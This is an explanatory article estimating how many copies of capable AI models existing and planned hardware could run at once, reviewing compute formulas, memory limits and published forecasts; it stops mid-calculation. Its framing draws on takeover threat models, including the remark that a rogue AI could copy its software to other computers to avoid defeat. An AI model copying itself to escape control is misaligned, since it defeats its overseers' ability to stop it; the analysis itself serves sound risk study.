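# Could many highly capable AI systems run at once, and could they surpass the people who built them?

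## What exactly is claimed, and what does it take to train and to run an AI model?

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude is a very large file of numbers, plus a program that uses them to continue a piece of text. A company trains the model by computing those numbers, which takes weeks or months. It can then run the finished model for as many people as its machines can serve. Current models also work as agents, carrying out long tasks in many steps with tools such as a code editor or a browser. Some researchers fear that more capable future systems will act against human interests in ways that people cannot stop.

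A common reply to that fear is that capable systems need so many resources that only a few could run, that those few would be up against about eight billion people, and that people cannot build something more capable than themselves. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) sorts some three dozen similar objections into six categories and lists "Superintelligence is Impossible" among the technical ones.

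### The three premises

The claim has three premises. The cost premise is that running a capable system is so expensive that only a few could exist. The numbers premise is that humanity would outnumber those few systems. The maker premise is that a created intelligence cannot surpass its developers.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, made a detailed quantitative case for a claim close to the cost premise. They estimated the chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would do nearly all valuable work for under $25 an hour by 2043. They based its compute needs on the human brain, which they put at 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP per second. They judged the hardware of the day about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than a brain and expected no more than a hundredfold improvement within 15 years. They gave a 16% chance that running costs would fall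 far enough, and a 46% chance that the world would then build enough chips and power plants. Multiplying these by the probabilities of eight other conditions gave an overall chance of 0.4%. Their claim is weaker than "only a few could exist", since they allow that an expensive superhuman system might appear well before a cheap one.

The numbers premise is trivially true, since a few AI systems are fewer than eight billion people. It is persuasive because people also run the power stations and the repair crews. *Wouldn't humans triumph over a rogue AI*, a question-and-answer page for newcomers, gives the usual response that an AI could copy its software to other computers. This is an objection to the cost premise, because the systems would then not be few. It leaves open what would happen if they were.

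*Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019) gives a formal argument for the maker premise. It ranks idealised machines by the largest computable ordinal, a type of infinite number, that each one knows. A designer who knows its machine's code, and knows that the machine believes only mathematical truths, can work out an ordinal larger than any the machine knows, so the designer ranks higher. The paper points out that the argument no longer holds when two designers each know only part of the code.

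The premises can fail separately. If the cost premise is false and the maker premise true, there could be enormous numbers of systems, none more capable than a good engineer. Holden Karnofsky took that case seriously in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes, arguing that "merely human-level" systems could come to rival humanity in population and resources. In the reverse case, a single slow, ruinously expensive machine could still have better ideas than anyone who built it. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) makes this point about hardware limits, which might hold an AI to human speed and still leave it "qualitatively superintelligent". Allyn-Feuer and Sanders similarly grant that a catastrophic feat of design needs doing only once, so its cost hardly matters. One can also accept both of these premises but reject the numbers premise, by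 arguing that the number of systems is the wrong measure when one system can work much faster than one person.

The reassurance needs all three premises together. Breaking one of them breaks the reassurance, though it does not by itself establish any danger.

### Two slippery words

"Prohibitive" can mean physically impossible, unaffordable, or slow to build, and evidence for one of these is often poor evidence for another.

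Physical impossibility is the easiest to check, and physics alone does not keep the number of AI workers small. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) estimates that physical law would permit around 10^40 FLOP of computation a year on Earth. If the work of one human brain takes about 10^23 FLOP a year, that is enough for 10^17 virtual workers. The brain figure is very uncertain, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate is at least 30,000 times higher. Even at the top of their range, that much computation would support some 300 billion workers, about 40 for every living person.

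The disagreement over the brain does matter for affordability, because a factor of 30,000 or more in the compute per worker can decide whether that worker is cheap or very expensive to run. Anyone who calls human-level AI unaffordable should therefore say how much compute it takes. Dettmers, in *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, likewise asks readers to judge forecasts of AGI against "the physical reality of computation".

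Expanding the supply of computing also takes time. Nautilus' *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI* objects to forecasts of giant computing clusters and robot factories, arguing that scaling up one high-end product requires scaling up everything that goes into it, and that the steps that need people are slow. Shortages in 2026 are consistent with this argument. In late March, heavy users of Anthropic's Claude reported hitting five-hour usage limits within 20 minutes. In Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, AI policy researcher Lennart Heim said that chip factories, gas turbines and memory plants cannot multiply their output on short notice the way software firms can. Such bottlenecks affect when large numbers of systems can run, but do not permanently limit how many can.

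"Surpass" can also mean several things. A chess program that beats its programmer has surpassed one developer at one task, and nobody disputes that this happens. Beating the best specialist in a field is harder. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) adopts a still more demanding definition from the mathematician I. J. Good, in which a superintelligent machine can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Even this definition compares the machine only with individuals, whereas an AI company is a large group of specialists with shared tools and records, and humanity as a whole is a much larger group.

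*Building Safer AGI* quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between three kinds of superintelligence. A system may do what a human mind does but faster (speed), it may be better in kind (quality), or it may consist of many lesser minds that jointly outperform anything now existing (collective). In the collective sense, many copies of a system might outdo the organisation that made them even if no single copy outdoes its best employee. A defender of the maker premise therefore has to say whether the comparison is with an individual or with a whole organisation. If it is with an organisation, the number of copies does matter.

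### Parameters, tokens and two formulas

How many copies can run depends on what a copy costs, and two short formulas give a first estimate.

Nearly all current language models use a design called the transformer, a stack of layers that multiply incoming numbers by stored numbers, called parameters, and add up the results. The model takes in and produces text as tokens, which are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. In training, the model predicts the next token of an existing text. The training program compares the prediction with the real token and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. This happens trillions of times. Using the finished model is called inference. The model processes the text so far, produces one token, adds it to the text and repeats.

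The rules of thumb are:

- training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens
- inference compute ≈ 2 × parameters, for each token

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) set out both, and the appendix to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper on OpenAI's GPT-3, explains the factors. When a token passes through the model, called the forward pass, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 operations. Training also needs a backward pass, which calculates how the error depends on each parameter and on the intermediate values that the layers pass along. Each of those two calculations takes about as many operations as the forward pass, so the backward pass adds 4, for a total of 6. Researchers still use these factors, and *ScAn-Bench* (2026) derives the same 6.

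In many recent models only some of the parameters count. A mixture-of-experts model contains many alternative blocks in each layer and sends each token through a few of them, so the formulas take the active parameters, not the total. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that its V4-Pro model has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for any token, and that it trained the model on 33 trillion tokens. The formulas then give:

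- training: 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP
- inference: 2 × 49 billion ≈ 10^11 FLOP per token

The training figure covers only the main run, not later fine-tuning or failed experiments. Even so, it is about a hundred trillion times the computation needed to produce one token of output, which is why a developer with enough computing power to train a model can also run a great many copies of it.

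The formulas leave out attention, the work a transformer does to look back over all the earlier text (its context) for every new token. This work grows with the length of the text. According to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, in a model of ordinary proportions the extra compute, as a fraction of the basic 2 × parameters, is the context length divided by 12 times the model's width. Meta's LLaMA 2-13B, an older model, has a width of 5,120. At 8,192 tokens of context, attention adds about 13%, which is small enough to ignore. At a million tokens, if the model could handle them, attention would take about 16 times as much compute as everything else.

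Agents build up long contexts, so developers have worked hard to reduce this term. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that going from 4,000 tokens of context to a million raises the compute needed for each new token by only a quarter. The model uses 16 billion active parameters when it writes and 8 billion when it reads its input, so applying the writing figure to every token would overstate the compute used by an agent that mostly reads code and web pages.

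### Why one set of parameters serves many users

To generate a token, a chip has to fetch the model's parameters from its high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as well as do the arithmetic. For a single user, fetching the parameters takes far longer than the arithmetic, so dividing the chip's FLOPs per second by the FLOPs needed per token overestimates its capacity.

The chapter *All About Transformer Inference* in the online textbook How To Scale Your Model works this out for Google's TPU v5e chip, which can do about 240 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. A parameter commonly takes up two bytes, and one session does only two operations with it, or one per byte. A chip serving one session therefore leaves more than 99% of its arithmetic capacity idle.

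The remedy is batching, in which the chip reads each parameter once and applies it to many sessions before fetching the next. Each session in the batch gets one new token per step, as the chip-research institute imec explains in *What is your GPU*. On the TPU v5e, the arithmetic takes as long as reading the parameters when the batch reaches about 240 sessions. The sessions all share one set of parameters. Epoch AI, a research organisation, notes that frontier models train on tens of thousands of chips while "each instance" needs only a few dozen. An instance here is the group of chips that holds the parameters, so it can serve many copies at once if a copy means one running session.

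What the sessions cannot share is their memory of their own text. For each token that a session has read or written, the model stores intermediate results so that it need not recompute them. This store is the KV cache (for "keys" and "values", the two sets of numbers that attention uses). Its size is:

2 × bytes per number × size of each attention head × number of key-value heads × layers × tokens

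Heads are the parallel units a model uses to look back at earlier tokens. LLaMA 2-13B has 40 heads in each of its 40 layers, each head of size 128, so it stores 819,200 bytes per token, or 6.7 GB for a session of 8,192 tokens. Its parameters take up 26 GB, less than the memory for four such sessions.

How To Scale Your Model puts this model on eight TPU v5e chips, which hold about 137 GB between them. Memory runs out beyond 16 sessions, a long way short of 240. Speed suffers too, because at every step the chips must read all the caches as well as the parameters:

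shortest time per step = (sessions × cache per session + parameter memory) ÷ memory bandwidth

With one session, the eight chips could produce at most about 200 tokens a second. With 16 sessions, they could produce about 790 in total, but each user would get only a quarter of the speed. Even with unlimited memory, 240 sessions would raise the total only to about 960. These are theoretical limits, but measurements also suggest that memory access slows inference. *Mind the Memory Gap* (2025) found that in large batches, the attention step spent over half its cycles waiting for data in every model tested. Spreading a model over more chips adds network delays between them, which Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* identifies as a critical limit on fast inference.

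Mixture-of-experts models need even more memory, since the chips must hold all the experts even though each token uses only a few. V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion parameters would fill at least 800 GB at four bits each, the memory of ten Nvidia H100 chips, before the first session starts. *Efficient LLM Inference* (2025) likewise puts the requirement for serving large models at hundreds of gigabytes per server. The memory for the parameters is fixed, so the amount per session falls as more sessions run.

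The memory each session needs has fallen steeply. If LLaMA 2-13B shares each set of keys and values among five attention heads, its cache shrinks fivefold. In the textbook's example, 64 sessions then fit on the same eight chips and together produce about 3,760 tokens a second. Sessions that begin with identical instructions can also share that part of the cache, which suits many agents doing the same job. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash needs 890 bytes per token for the part of its cache that grows with the text, 1/437 of what the company's first model needed. For a session with a million tokens of context, that comes to about 0.9 GB, whereas LLaMA 2-13B's design would need 819 GB.

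## How many copies could the computers that trained a model run?

The formulas for training and inference both contain the number of active parameters, so it cancels when one divides the first by the second. For a model with P active parameters and D training tokens:

(6 × P × D) ÷ (2 × P) = 3D

A developer that uses as much compute to run a model as it used to train it can therefore process about three times as many tokens as the model was trained on. This ratio is the same for models of any size, because a bigger model needs proportionally more compute per token for both training and running.

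Training a model with 100 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. With the same amount of compute, the trained model could generate 60 trillion tokens. A copy running nonstop at 50 tokens a second writes about 1.6 billion tokens a year, so 60 trillion is a year's output for about 38,000 copies.

The number of copies that can run at once depends on how quickly the developer trained the model. If training took three months, the same machines can also process the 60 trillion tokens in three months, running about 150,000 copies at a time for as long as the owner keeps the machines on. During training, those machines were already processing 2.5 million tokens a second. Lukas Finnveden argues in *Before smart AI there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs* (2023) that a large model needs so much data that its developer has to process many texts in parallel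 to finish training in a reasonable time, and that hardware capable of this can also run many copies.

### What the calculation assumes

The main assumption is that chips work as efficiently in inference as in training, though they are usually less efficient in inference. In training, the whole text is available from the start, so the chips can apply each parameter to thousands of tokens before fetching the next. Memory therefore rarely slows them down as it does when a copy is writing. For example, the eight TPU chips running LLaMA 2-13B could do enough arithmetic for roughly 60,000 tokens a second, many times what their memory permitted even with the smaller cache.

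Large companies probably do better than that. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) assumes that a leading AI company achieves about 30% of its chips' peak arithmetic speed overall, and that OpenAI achieved about 10% when serving customers in 2024. At those rates, the estimate of 150,000 copies falls to 50,000.

Other corrections raise the number. Models can often run at a lower numerical precision than they need in training, which lets the same chips produce more tokens. The main training run also uses only part of a company's compute. Dean estimates that OpenAI used about 40% of its compute for training in 2024, and about 60% of that for the main run. If a company with that split used all its chips to run copies, it could run about four times as many as the 3D formula gives.

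So the formula could easily be wrong by a factor of three or four in either direction, and by more for a model with an inefficient cache. Published estimates differ by much more than this.

### Why the published estimates are so far apart

Holden Karnofsky gives one of the largest estimates on Cold Takes, where he writes that the compute used to train the model could run "several hundred million copies for about a year each". He assumed that the first AI able to do whatever a remote worker can do would take 10^30 FLOP to train and 10^14 FLOP per second to run, so the training compute would be enough for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years, of running time. He adapted both inputs from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which estimates the compute that future AI will need partly by comparison with the brain. He chose values consistent with such an AI arriving around 2036, and notes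 that Cotra's central values would give even more copies.

Finnveden estimated that the chips used to train a model could run about 500,000 copies of it, each producing 50 tokens a second. He imagined a training run that used a quarter of the world's AI chips, as of 2023, for a year. He assumed 20 training tokens per parameter, the ratio used for DeepMind's Chinchilla model, so the model would have about 11 trillion parameters. The same chips could then produce 23 million tokens a second in total, which Finnveden treats as a rough lower bound. A smaller training run would produce a smaller model, and the world's chips could run more copies of it.

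Most of the gap between these two estimates comes from how much computing each assumes for training relative to running the model. If Karnofsky's copies wrote 50 tokens a second, the 3D formula would imply a training run equivalent to 170,000 trillion tokens, about 5,000 times what DeepSeek used for V4-Pro. The equivalent for Finnveden's hypothetical model is about 220 trillion. Karnofsky's figure is hard to reach by training on text, but a model that learns from long tasks might reach it. Finnveden includes a term for this case. If each lesson takes an hour's work, training needs far more computing relative to running. With 100 trillion parameters, three months of training and hour-long lessons, he gets about a trillion tokens a second, compared with 200 million for a year of ordinary training on text.

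Forecasts for future models diverge for the same reason. Suppose a developer has 10,000 times the compute of the example above and again trains for three months. The number of copies then depends on whether the extra compute goes into a bigger model or into more data:

| Use of the extra compute | Active parameters | Training tokens | Copies at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on data | 100 billion | 200,000 trillion | 1.5 billion |
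| Equally on size and data | 10 trillion | 2,000 trillion | 15 million |
| All on size | 1,000 trillion | 20 trillion | 150,000 |

The top row applies if the compute needed to run a model stays the same per token as models improve. The middle row applies if developers keep the ratio of training tokens to parameters fixed, in which case compute per token grows with the square root of training compute. The bottom row shows what would have to happen for the number of copies to stop growing, though nobody plans to train the model it describes.

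Karnofsky's calculation is just as sensitive to the amount of computation needed to run one mind. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate for the human brain is at least a million times his figure. With their estimate and his figure for training computation, the number of copies falls from several hundred million to about 300 at most, which is close to "only a few". The combination is odd, though, because a model that needs so much computation to run would presumably need far more than 10^30 FLOP to train, and the computers used for that training could run more copies.

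The number of copies also depends on what counts as one worker. Fifty tokens a second is much faster than a person thinks in words. Finnveden puts ordinary reading at about five words a second, or around seven tokens, and speech at perhaps half that. The chips that run 38,000 copies in the example could instead run 285,000 at reading speed, or 570,000 at speaking speed. Counting in full-time equivalents multiplies any of these figures by 4.2, because a copy can work all 168 hours of the week and a full-time employee works about 40. But a model may need many more words than a person to reach the same conclusion. If it needs a thousand times as many, the 285,000 copies running at reading speed would do the work of only 285 people.

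### The AI 2027 forecast

Dean's *Compute Forecast* is a supplement to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems automate AI research and become superintelligent by the end of 2027. He estimates that by then the leading company could run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed, using 6% of its compute. A more detailed table in the supplement gives 600,000 copies at 430 tokens a second, less than half as much output.

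He starts from memory rather than training compute. He imagines a specialised inference chip with 17.8 terabytes of fast memory, a bandwidth of 720 terabytes a second and the computing power of 100 H100s. A model with 10 trillion parameters takes up 5 terabytes at four bits per parameter. With some memory reserved for other purposes, 11 terabytes are left for the caches, enough for 440 sessions of 20,000 tokens. To generate the next token in every session, the chip has to read all 16 terabytes of parameters and caches, which it can do 45 times a second. A thousand such chips would therefore run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second each.

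The same chips could run fewer copies much faster. If each instance of the model runs on ten chips and serves only ten sessions, the thousand chips run 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second each. Each copy is 30 times as fast, but total output falls from about 20 million tokens a second to 1.35 million. "A million copies at 50 times human speed" is thus only one of the combinations of number and speed that a company could choose.

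The 440,000 figure looks optimistic because it is based only on memory. At two operations per parameter, those copies would need about 4 × 10^20 FLOP per second, four times what 100,000 H100s can do at 16-bit precision. Even at four-bit precision, they would use nearly all of the chips' computing capacity.

The end of 2027 is still more than a year away, but Dean's number of copies per chip can already be compared with a newer estimate. His million copies occupy hardware equal to about a million H100s, and he expects the world to have 100 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. At the same ratio, those would run 60 to 100 million copies. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated from chip memory that chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million frontier-model agents, so Dean's number of copies per chip now looks ordinary. His assumptions about what the copies can do are much more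 speculative. He assumes that during 2027 the best model will shrink from 10 trillion parameters to 2 trillion while going from the level of a median human researcher to far beyond any human researcher. For early 2027, before most of that happens, he projects 300,000 copies at about 20 times human speed.

His sessions of 20,000 tokens also look short, given that some models can handle a million. In his design, a million-token session would need 1.25 terabytes of memory, so a chip could hold eight of them instead of 440. Designs with much smaller caches, like DeepSeek's, partly solve this problem. Even so, Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* forecasts a shortage of computing soon, especially for agents with long contexts.

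### What if every task needs a great deal of thinking?

All these estimates treat a token as a fairly fixed amount of work. Since OpenAI announced its o1 model in 2024, developers have got better results by having models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, or make many attempts and keep the best. This extra computation, called test-time compute, is the most serious reason to doubt that large numbers of copies could run at once. The first system able to do a job might need an enormous amount of it, which would leave computing power for fewer copies.

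Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, estimated that the chips used to train a future model could run millions of copies of it. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Toby Ord, a philosopher who works on the risks from AI, replies that if developers improve a model by using 100 times as much compute on each task, the chips can handle only 1% as many tasks at once. In the running example, 150,000 copies would do the work of 1,500. Ord adds that the first human-level systems might cost more than the people they could replace, which would let researchers study the systems and political leaders see them before they had much effect. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* also predicts fewer copies and a higher initial cost.

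A hundredfold increase is plausible. Ord notes that OpenAI's o3 used 10,000 times as much compute on one benchmark as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model. He also cites research suggesting that ten times the inference compute improves results about as much as three to ten times the training compute. A developer could therefore reach a given level of performance with less training compute and more inference compute. It would then have a smaller cluster, and each copy would need more compute to run.

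How few workers might that leave? A calculation from spending gives an idea:

- A company that spends $5 billion a year on compute, roughly what OpenAI spent in 2024, spends about $570,000 an hour.
- If spending triples every year, after three years it comes to about $15 million an hour.
- Suppose a top human expert costs $300 an hour and an AI of the same ability costs ten times as much, or $3,000.
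- The whole budget then pays for about 5,000 such systems at once.
- Each works around the clock, about four times a human working week, so together they equal about 20,000 experts.

Twenty thousand experts are more than "a few", but Karnofsky's figure is more than 10,000 times larger. The estimate of 20,000 depends on a guess that an AI expert costs ten times as much as a human one. If it cost a hundred times as much, the company would have 2,000 expert equivalents, and if it cost the same, 200,000. The estimate also leaves the company nothing to spend on training, experiments or customers.

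Finnveden had expected something similar in 2023 but drew a different conclusion. He argued that if the world can always produce at least 23 million tokens a second from its best model, AI research will be more than fully automated by the time a token is worth as much as a second of a human researcher's time. AI would therefore overtake human researchers earlier, while each token was still worth much less, by thinking at length, dividing up tasks and generating many candidate solutions. From outside, the whole collection might look like one very clever system. A later review of the post objected that o1 and its successors improve the quality of the thinking as well as the quantity, so "lots of mediocre thinking" may be the wrong description. The review added that models had become faster as they improved, with 100 tokens a second common and specialised hardware reaching about 1,000.

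### How long would the cost last?

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that compute per task has risen partly because models now take on jobs that would also take a person much longer. If an AI does a one-hour job for $10 and a ten-hour job for $100, the cost per job has risen tenfold, but so has the cost of paying a person to do it. The number of affordable AI workers depends on the AI's cost as a fraction of the human cost.

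That fraction does rise when a model is working near its limits. The same post suggests that in fields where answers are easy to check, completing tasks twice as long might take eight times the compute, which would make the AI four times as expensive relative to a person. The author suspects that most progress in 2025 was of the cheaper kind, with exceptions such as the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The post explains what to measure, but its graphs illustrate the distinction with invented data rather than real measurements.

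There is better evidence on how quickly a given level of capability becomes cheaper. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord, estimates that the cost falls "very roughly" five- to tenfold a year. Its main example is FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27% of them. In December, GPT-5.2 on a low reasoning setting needed about 5 million. Each token cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year.

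The cost of having an AI do a given task falls for several reasons. Newer small models match older, larger ones, often through distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a large one's output. Models also learn to reason more concisely, and the chips and software that run them improve. Epoch AI notes that on the most optimistic trend, a task that costs $50,000 when an AI first manages it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 the year after.

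If the cost falls fivefold in a year and the budget triples again, the company could run 300,000 experts instead of 20,000. If the cost falls tenfold, it could run 600,000. At these rates, it would reach a million after about 14 to 17 months. If Epoch AI's trend holds for expert-level work, expensive reasoning would delay the large numbers by a year or two. By then the same company could probably also afford a few systems well beyond expert level, at the old high price.

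The trend may not hold for such work. Epoch AI itself warns that heavily distilled models tend to be brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so the measured fall in cost may be larger than the fall for real jobs. There is probably also a size below which a model cannot act as a capable general agent, however its developer trains it.

Developers can also shift computation from running a model to training it, a possibility that Ord discusses at length. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero did this in 2017. It played games against itself, searching through thousands of continuations before each move, and then trained its network to predict in a single pass what the search would have chosen. The improved network guided the next round of searching. If language models can learn in the same way, developers can run the long reasoning during training, and every copy afterwards gets some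 of the benefit with little computation.

Ord has since argued that this is an inefficient use of compute. From OpenAI's published charts, he estimated that raising a model's score on a mathematics contest from 20% to 80% takes either 100 times the inference compute or 10,000 times the compute for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from its own attempts. Epoch AI responds that the charts have few data points and no numbers on the horizontal axis, and that better algorithms can greatly change how fast scores rise with compute. In one comparison on much smaller models, a newer method improved more than twice as fast per tenfold increase in compute as an older one. Neither side has enough data to establish how much reinforcement learning compute is needed to replace a given amount of inference compute.

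### More compute can buy better copies and cheaper ones

Epoch AI argues that a company that doubles its computing power can more than double its output, because of what it calls the "train-once-deploy-many" property of AI. The company can run twice as many copies of its model and also train a better model, which gets more done with the same inference compute.

The derivation needs two assumptions. With a given model, twice the inference compute I produces twice the output. And a developer can cut training compute T by some factor x without losing output, provided it multiplies inference compute by x^c. Together they imply:

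output ∝ I × T^c

Epoch AI estimates that c is around 1, with substantial uncertainty. In its example, a company uses 10^26 FLOP for training and the same amount for inference. If c is 1, doubling either amount doubles output, and doubling both quadruples it. If c were only 0.5, doubling both would still multiply output by 2.8.

The 3D formula shows one way this can happen. Suppose a developer doubles the training compute of the earlier model, which had 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens. Instead of a larger model, the developer trains one half the size, with 50 billion parameters, on 80 trillion tokens. An inference budget equal to the new training budget then yields 240 trillion tokens instead of 60 trillion, four times as many for twice the compute. Output quadruples if the smaller model does each task as well and in as few tokens as the larger one did. At some point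 this condition fails. Epoch AI notes that such tradeoffs usually work over only a few orders of magnitude, and that every product takes some minimum amount of computation.

Human organisations get part of this benefit, since research makes all their workers more productive, but they cannot copy a trained engineer. An AI company can spend far more on training one model than anyone could spend on educating one person, because every copy shares the result. The formula also assumes that twice as many copies do twice as much useful work and that prices stay the same.

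## How many AI agents can existing and planned hardware run at once?

A developer's training cluster is only a small part of the world's AI hardware. One can estimate how many agents all of this hardware could run by measuring how many a single chip serves at a usable speed and multiplying by the number of chips. Most hardware tests are little help here because they use artificial requests of a fixed length, while an agent's context grows with every step.

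### Agents per chip

*First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026), by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models and hardware, describes a test designed for agents. The company recorded coding agents as they fixed problems in public software projects, in sessions of up to 200 turns. At each turn the agent has between 5,000 and 131,000 tokens of input, about 27,000 on average, and it often writes only a few hundred. The benchmark replays many sessions at once on the hardware under test, pausing wherever an agent would wait for a tool, typically for about a second. It doubles the number of sessions until the system becomes too slow, then searches for the largest number the system can sustain.

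A system meets the lowest level of service if 75% of requests get at least 20 tokens a second and 95% get their first token within ten seconds. The higher levels require 60 and 180 tokens a second, with shorter waits for the first token.

Nvidia gives these results for DeepSeek's V4-Pro on the GB300, from its recent Blackwell generation of chips, and on the older H200:

| | GB300 | H200 |
|---|---|---|
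| Agents per chip | 57.5 | 1.4 |
| Agents per megawatt | 61,400 | 2,600 |

Nvidia sells GB300s in racks of 72, so one rack could serve about 4,100 agents.

Nvidia lists these results under a target of 30 tokens a second, the slowest of its three tiers. The other two are 100 and 300, so Nvidia's tiers do not match those that Artificial Analysis lists. The same chips would serve fewer agents at a higher speed.

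The power figures cover the chips and their memory but not other processors, networking or cooling. Dividing agents per chip by agents per megawatt gives about 940 watts for each GB300 and 540 for each H200. If the rest of the data centre used as much power as the chips and their memory, a megawatt would support about 31,000 agents on GB300s.

The 41-fold gap per chip is partly due to the choice of model. V4-Pro's parameters take up at least 800 GB. A standard server with eight H200s has about 1,100 GB of memory, which leaves less than a third for the agents' contexts, while a GB300 rack has 20,700 GB. Nvidia's engineers also tuned the GB300 system for the test, whereas Artificial Analysis set up the H200 system itself and warns that the H200 may have more room for improvement.

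Jason Li, a researcher at Epoch AI, has built an index that compares chips on agents' work in general and shows a smaller gap. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report on the index, one GB300 is worth eight H200s. The index is calculated for sessions with 262,000 tokens of context already in memory. In a check with Kimi K3, a large open model, GB300s reached only about half of the calculated throughput.

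### Epoch AI's 2025 estimate, from tokens

Before anyone had measured agents per chip, Epoch AI tried a different route. In October 2025 it estimated how much human work OpenAI's GPT-5 could do on the hardware that the company used for inference. It needed to know how many tokens GPT-5 produced in a day, and worked this out in two ways:

- OpenAI had about 480,000 H100-equivalents for running models. At realistic efficiency, they could do around 10^25 FLOP a day. GPT-5 probably needs 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, which gives between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day.
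- ChatGPT sent about 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens each, with a quarter as much again for software that calls the model directly, that makes 20 trillion.

Epoch AI's median estimate was that OpenAI could generate 19 trillion GPT-5 tokens a day. People think at roughly 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. If a GPT-5 token accomplished as much as a token of human thought, OpenAI could have deployed 80 million digital workers.

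GPT-5 uses more tokens than that, however. METR, which tests AI models on tasks with known human completion times, found that the model typically used 100,000 to a million tokens on software tasks of the kind Epoch AI considered, which take a person about an hour. At that rate, a day's work takes 800,000 to 8 million tokens, and the number of workers falls to between 2.4 million and 24 million. Epoch AI's overall median estimate was 7 million, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

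The same post compares this with the older method of dividing a company's compute by a human brain's. If a brain performs 10^15 FLOP per second, OpenAI's hardware was equivalent to only about 100,000 workers. If it performs 10^20 to 10^21, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed, the hardware was equivalent to about one worker at most. GPT-5 was answering billions of messages a day on that hardware, so the brain's compute is a poor guide to how much an AI needs for tasks it can already do.

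The estimate was for one company and drew heavily on chat traffic, which is easier to serve than agents with long contexts. Nineteen trillion tokens a day is about 460 tokens a second for each H100-equivalent. In AA-AgentPerf, an H200 serving 1.4 agents at 30 tokens a second each produces about 42 tokens a second in total.

### Epoch AI's 2026 estimate, from memory

A year later, Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, counted running sessions instead of tokens. They started with projected shipments of HBM from 2025 through 2027, because the supply of this memory limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make. They then calculated how many GB300-equivalents the industry could produce and multiplied that number by the number of agents each could run.

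Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, an index of its research, puts the number of agents that the most capable models could run at once at 33 to 171 million. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives figures for individual models. The lowest is 30 to 60 million agents for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and the highest is 1.9 billion for V4-Pro.

Li and Bye then convert agents running nonstop into full-time equivalents, which multiplies each figure by 168 ÷ 40 = 4.2:

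| Model | Agents at once | Full-time equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 30–60 million | 126–252 million |
| Range for top models | 33–171 million | 139–718 million |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 1.9 billion | 8.0 billion |

Li and Bye round the middle row to between 140 and 700 million. For comparison, they put the number of knowledge workers in the United States at 100 million.

If the V4-Pro figure rests on Nvidia's 57.5 agents per chip, the memory shipments are enough for about 33 million GB300-equivalents. The range for top models is then only one to five agents per chip. This range is less certain because their developers disclose little about the models' design. Epoch AI lists the cost of an agent-hour among its inputs, presumably because prices are public and roughly indicate how much hardware each agent uses.

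By the end of 2025, Nvidia had sold 1.9 million GB200 chips and 1.5 million GB300 chips. At one to five agents per chip, they could run between 3 and 18 million agents on top models. These two types made up only about 40% of the world's AI computing power, so other chips would add to this total.

Global AI computing capacity reached the equivalent of 15 million H100 chips in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). It has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. Capacity for running agents has grown faster than raw computing power. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports a 4.6-fold rise in inference capacity, compared with a 2.6-fold rise in 8-bit computing power, mainly because of the switch from Hopper to Blackwell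 chips. Epoch AI expects growth to slow because the move to Nvidia's VR200 should bring a gain of only about 2.2 times per chip. Even so, Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, cite an Epoch AI projection that the number of AI chips in data centres will rise from about 20 million in August 2026 to 200 million by the end of 2028.

### Which assumptions matter most

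The choice of model affects the number of agents most. The same hardware can run 30 to 60 times as many agents with V4-Pro as with Fable 5. The figure of "billions of agents" therefore applies to a model that needs less compute, and its relevance depends on what that model can do.

The length of each agent's context matters nearly as much. In May 2026 Epoch AI calculated what the GB200s and GB300s sold by the end of 2025 could produce with Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters. A rack spends mostly arithmetic on reading its input and mostly memory traffic on writing its output. Because it can do both at once, a batch takes as long as the slower of the two. For B sessions on a GB200 rack, each reading 8,000 tokens and writing 1,000, the times are:

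- arithmetic: 1.5 × B milliseconds
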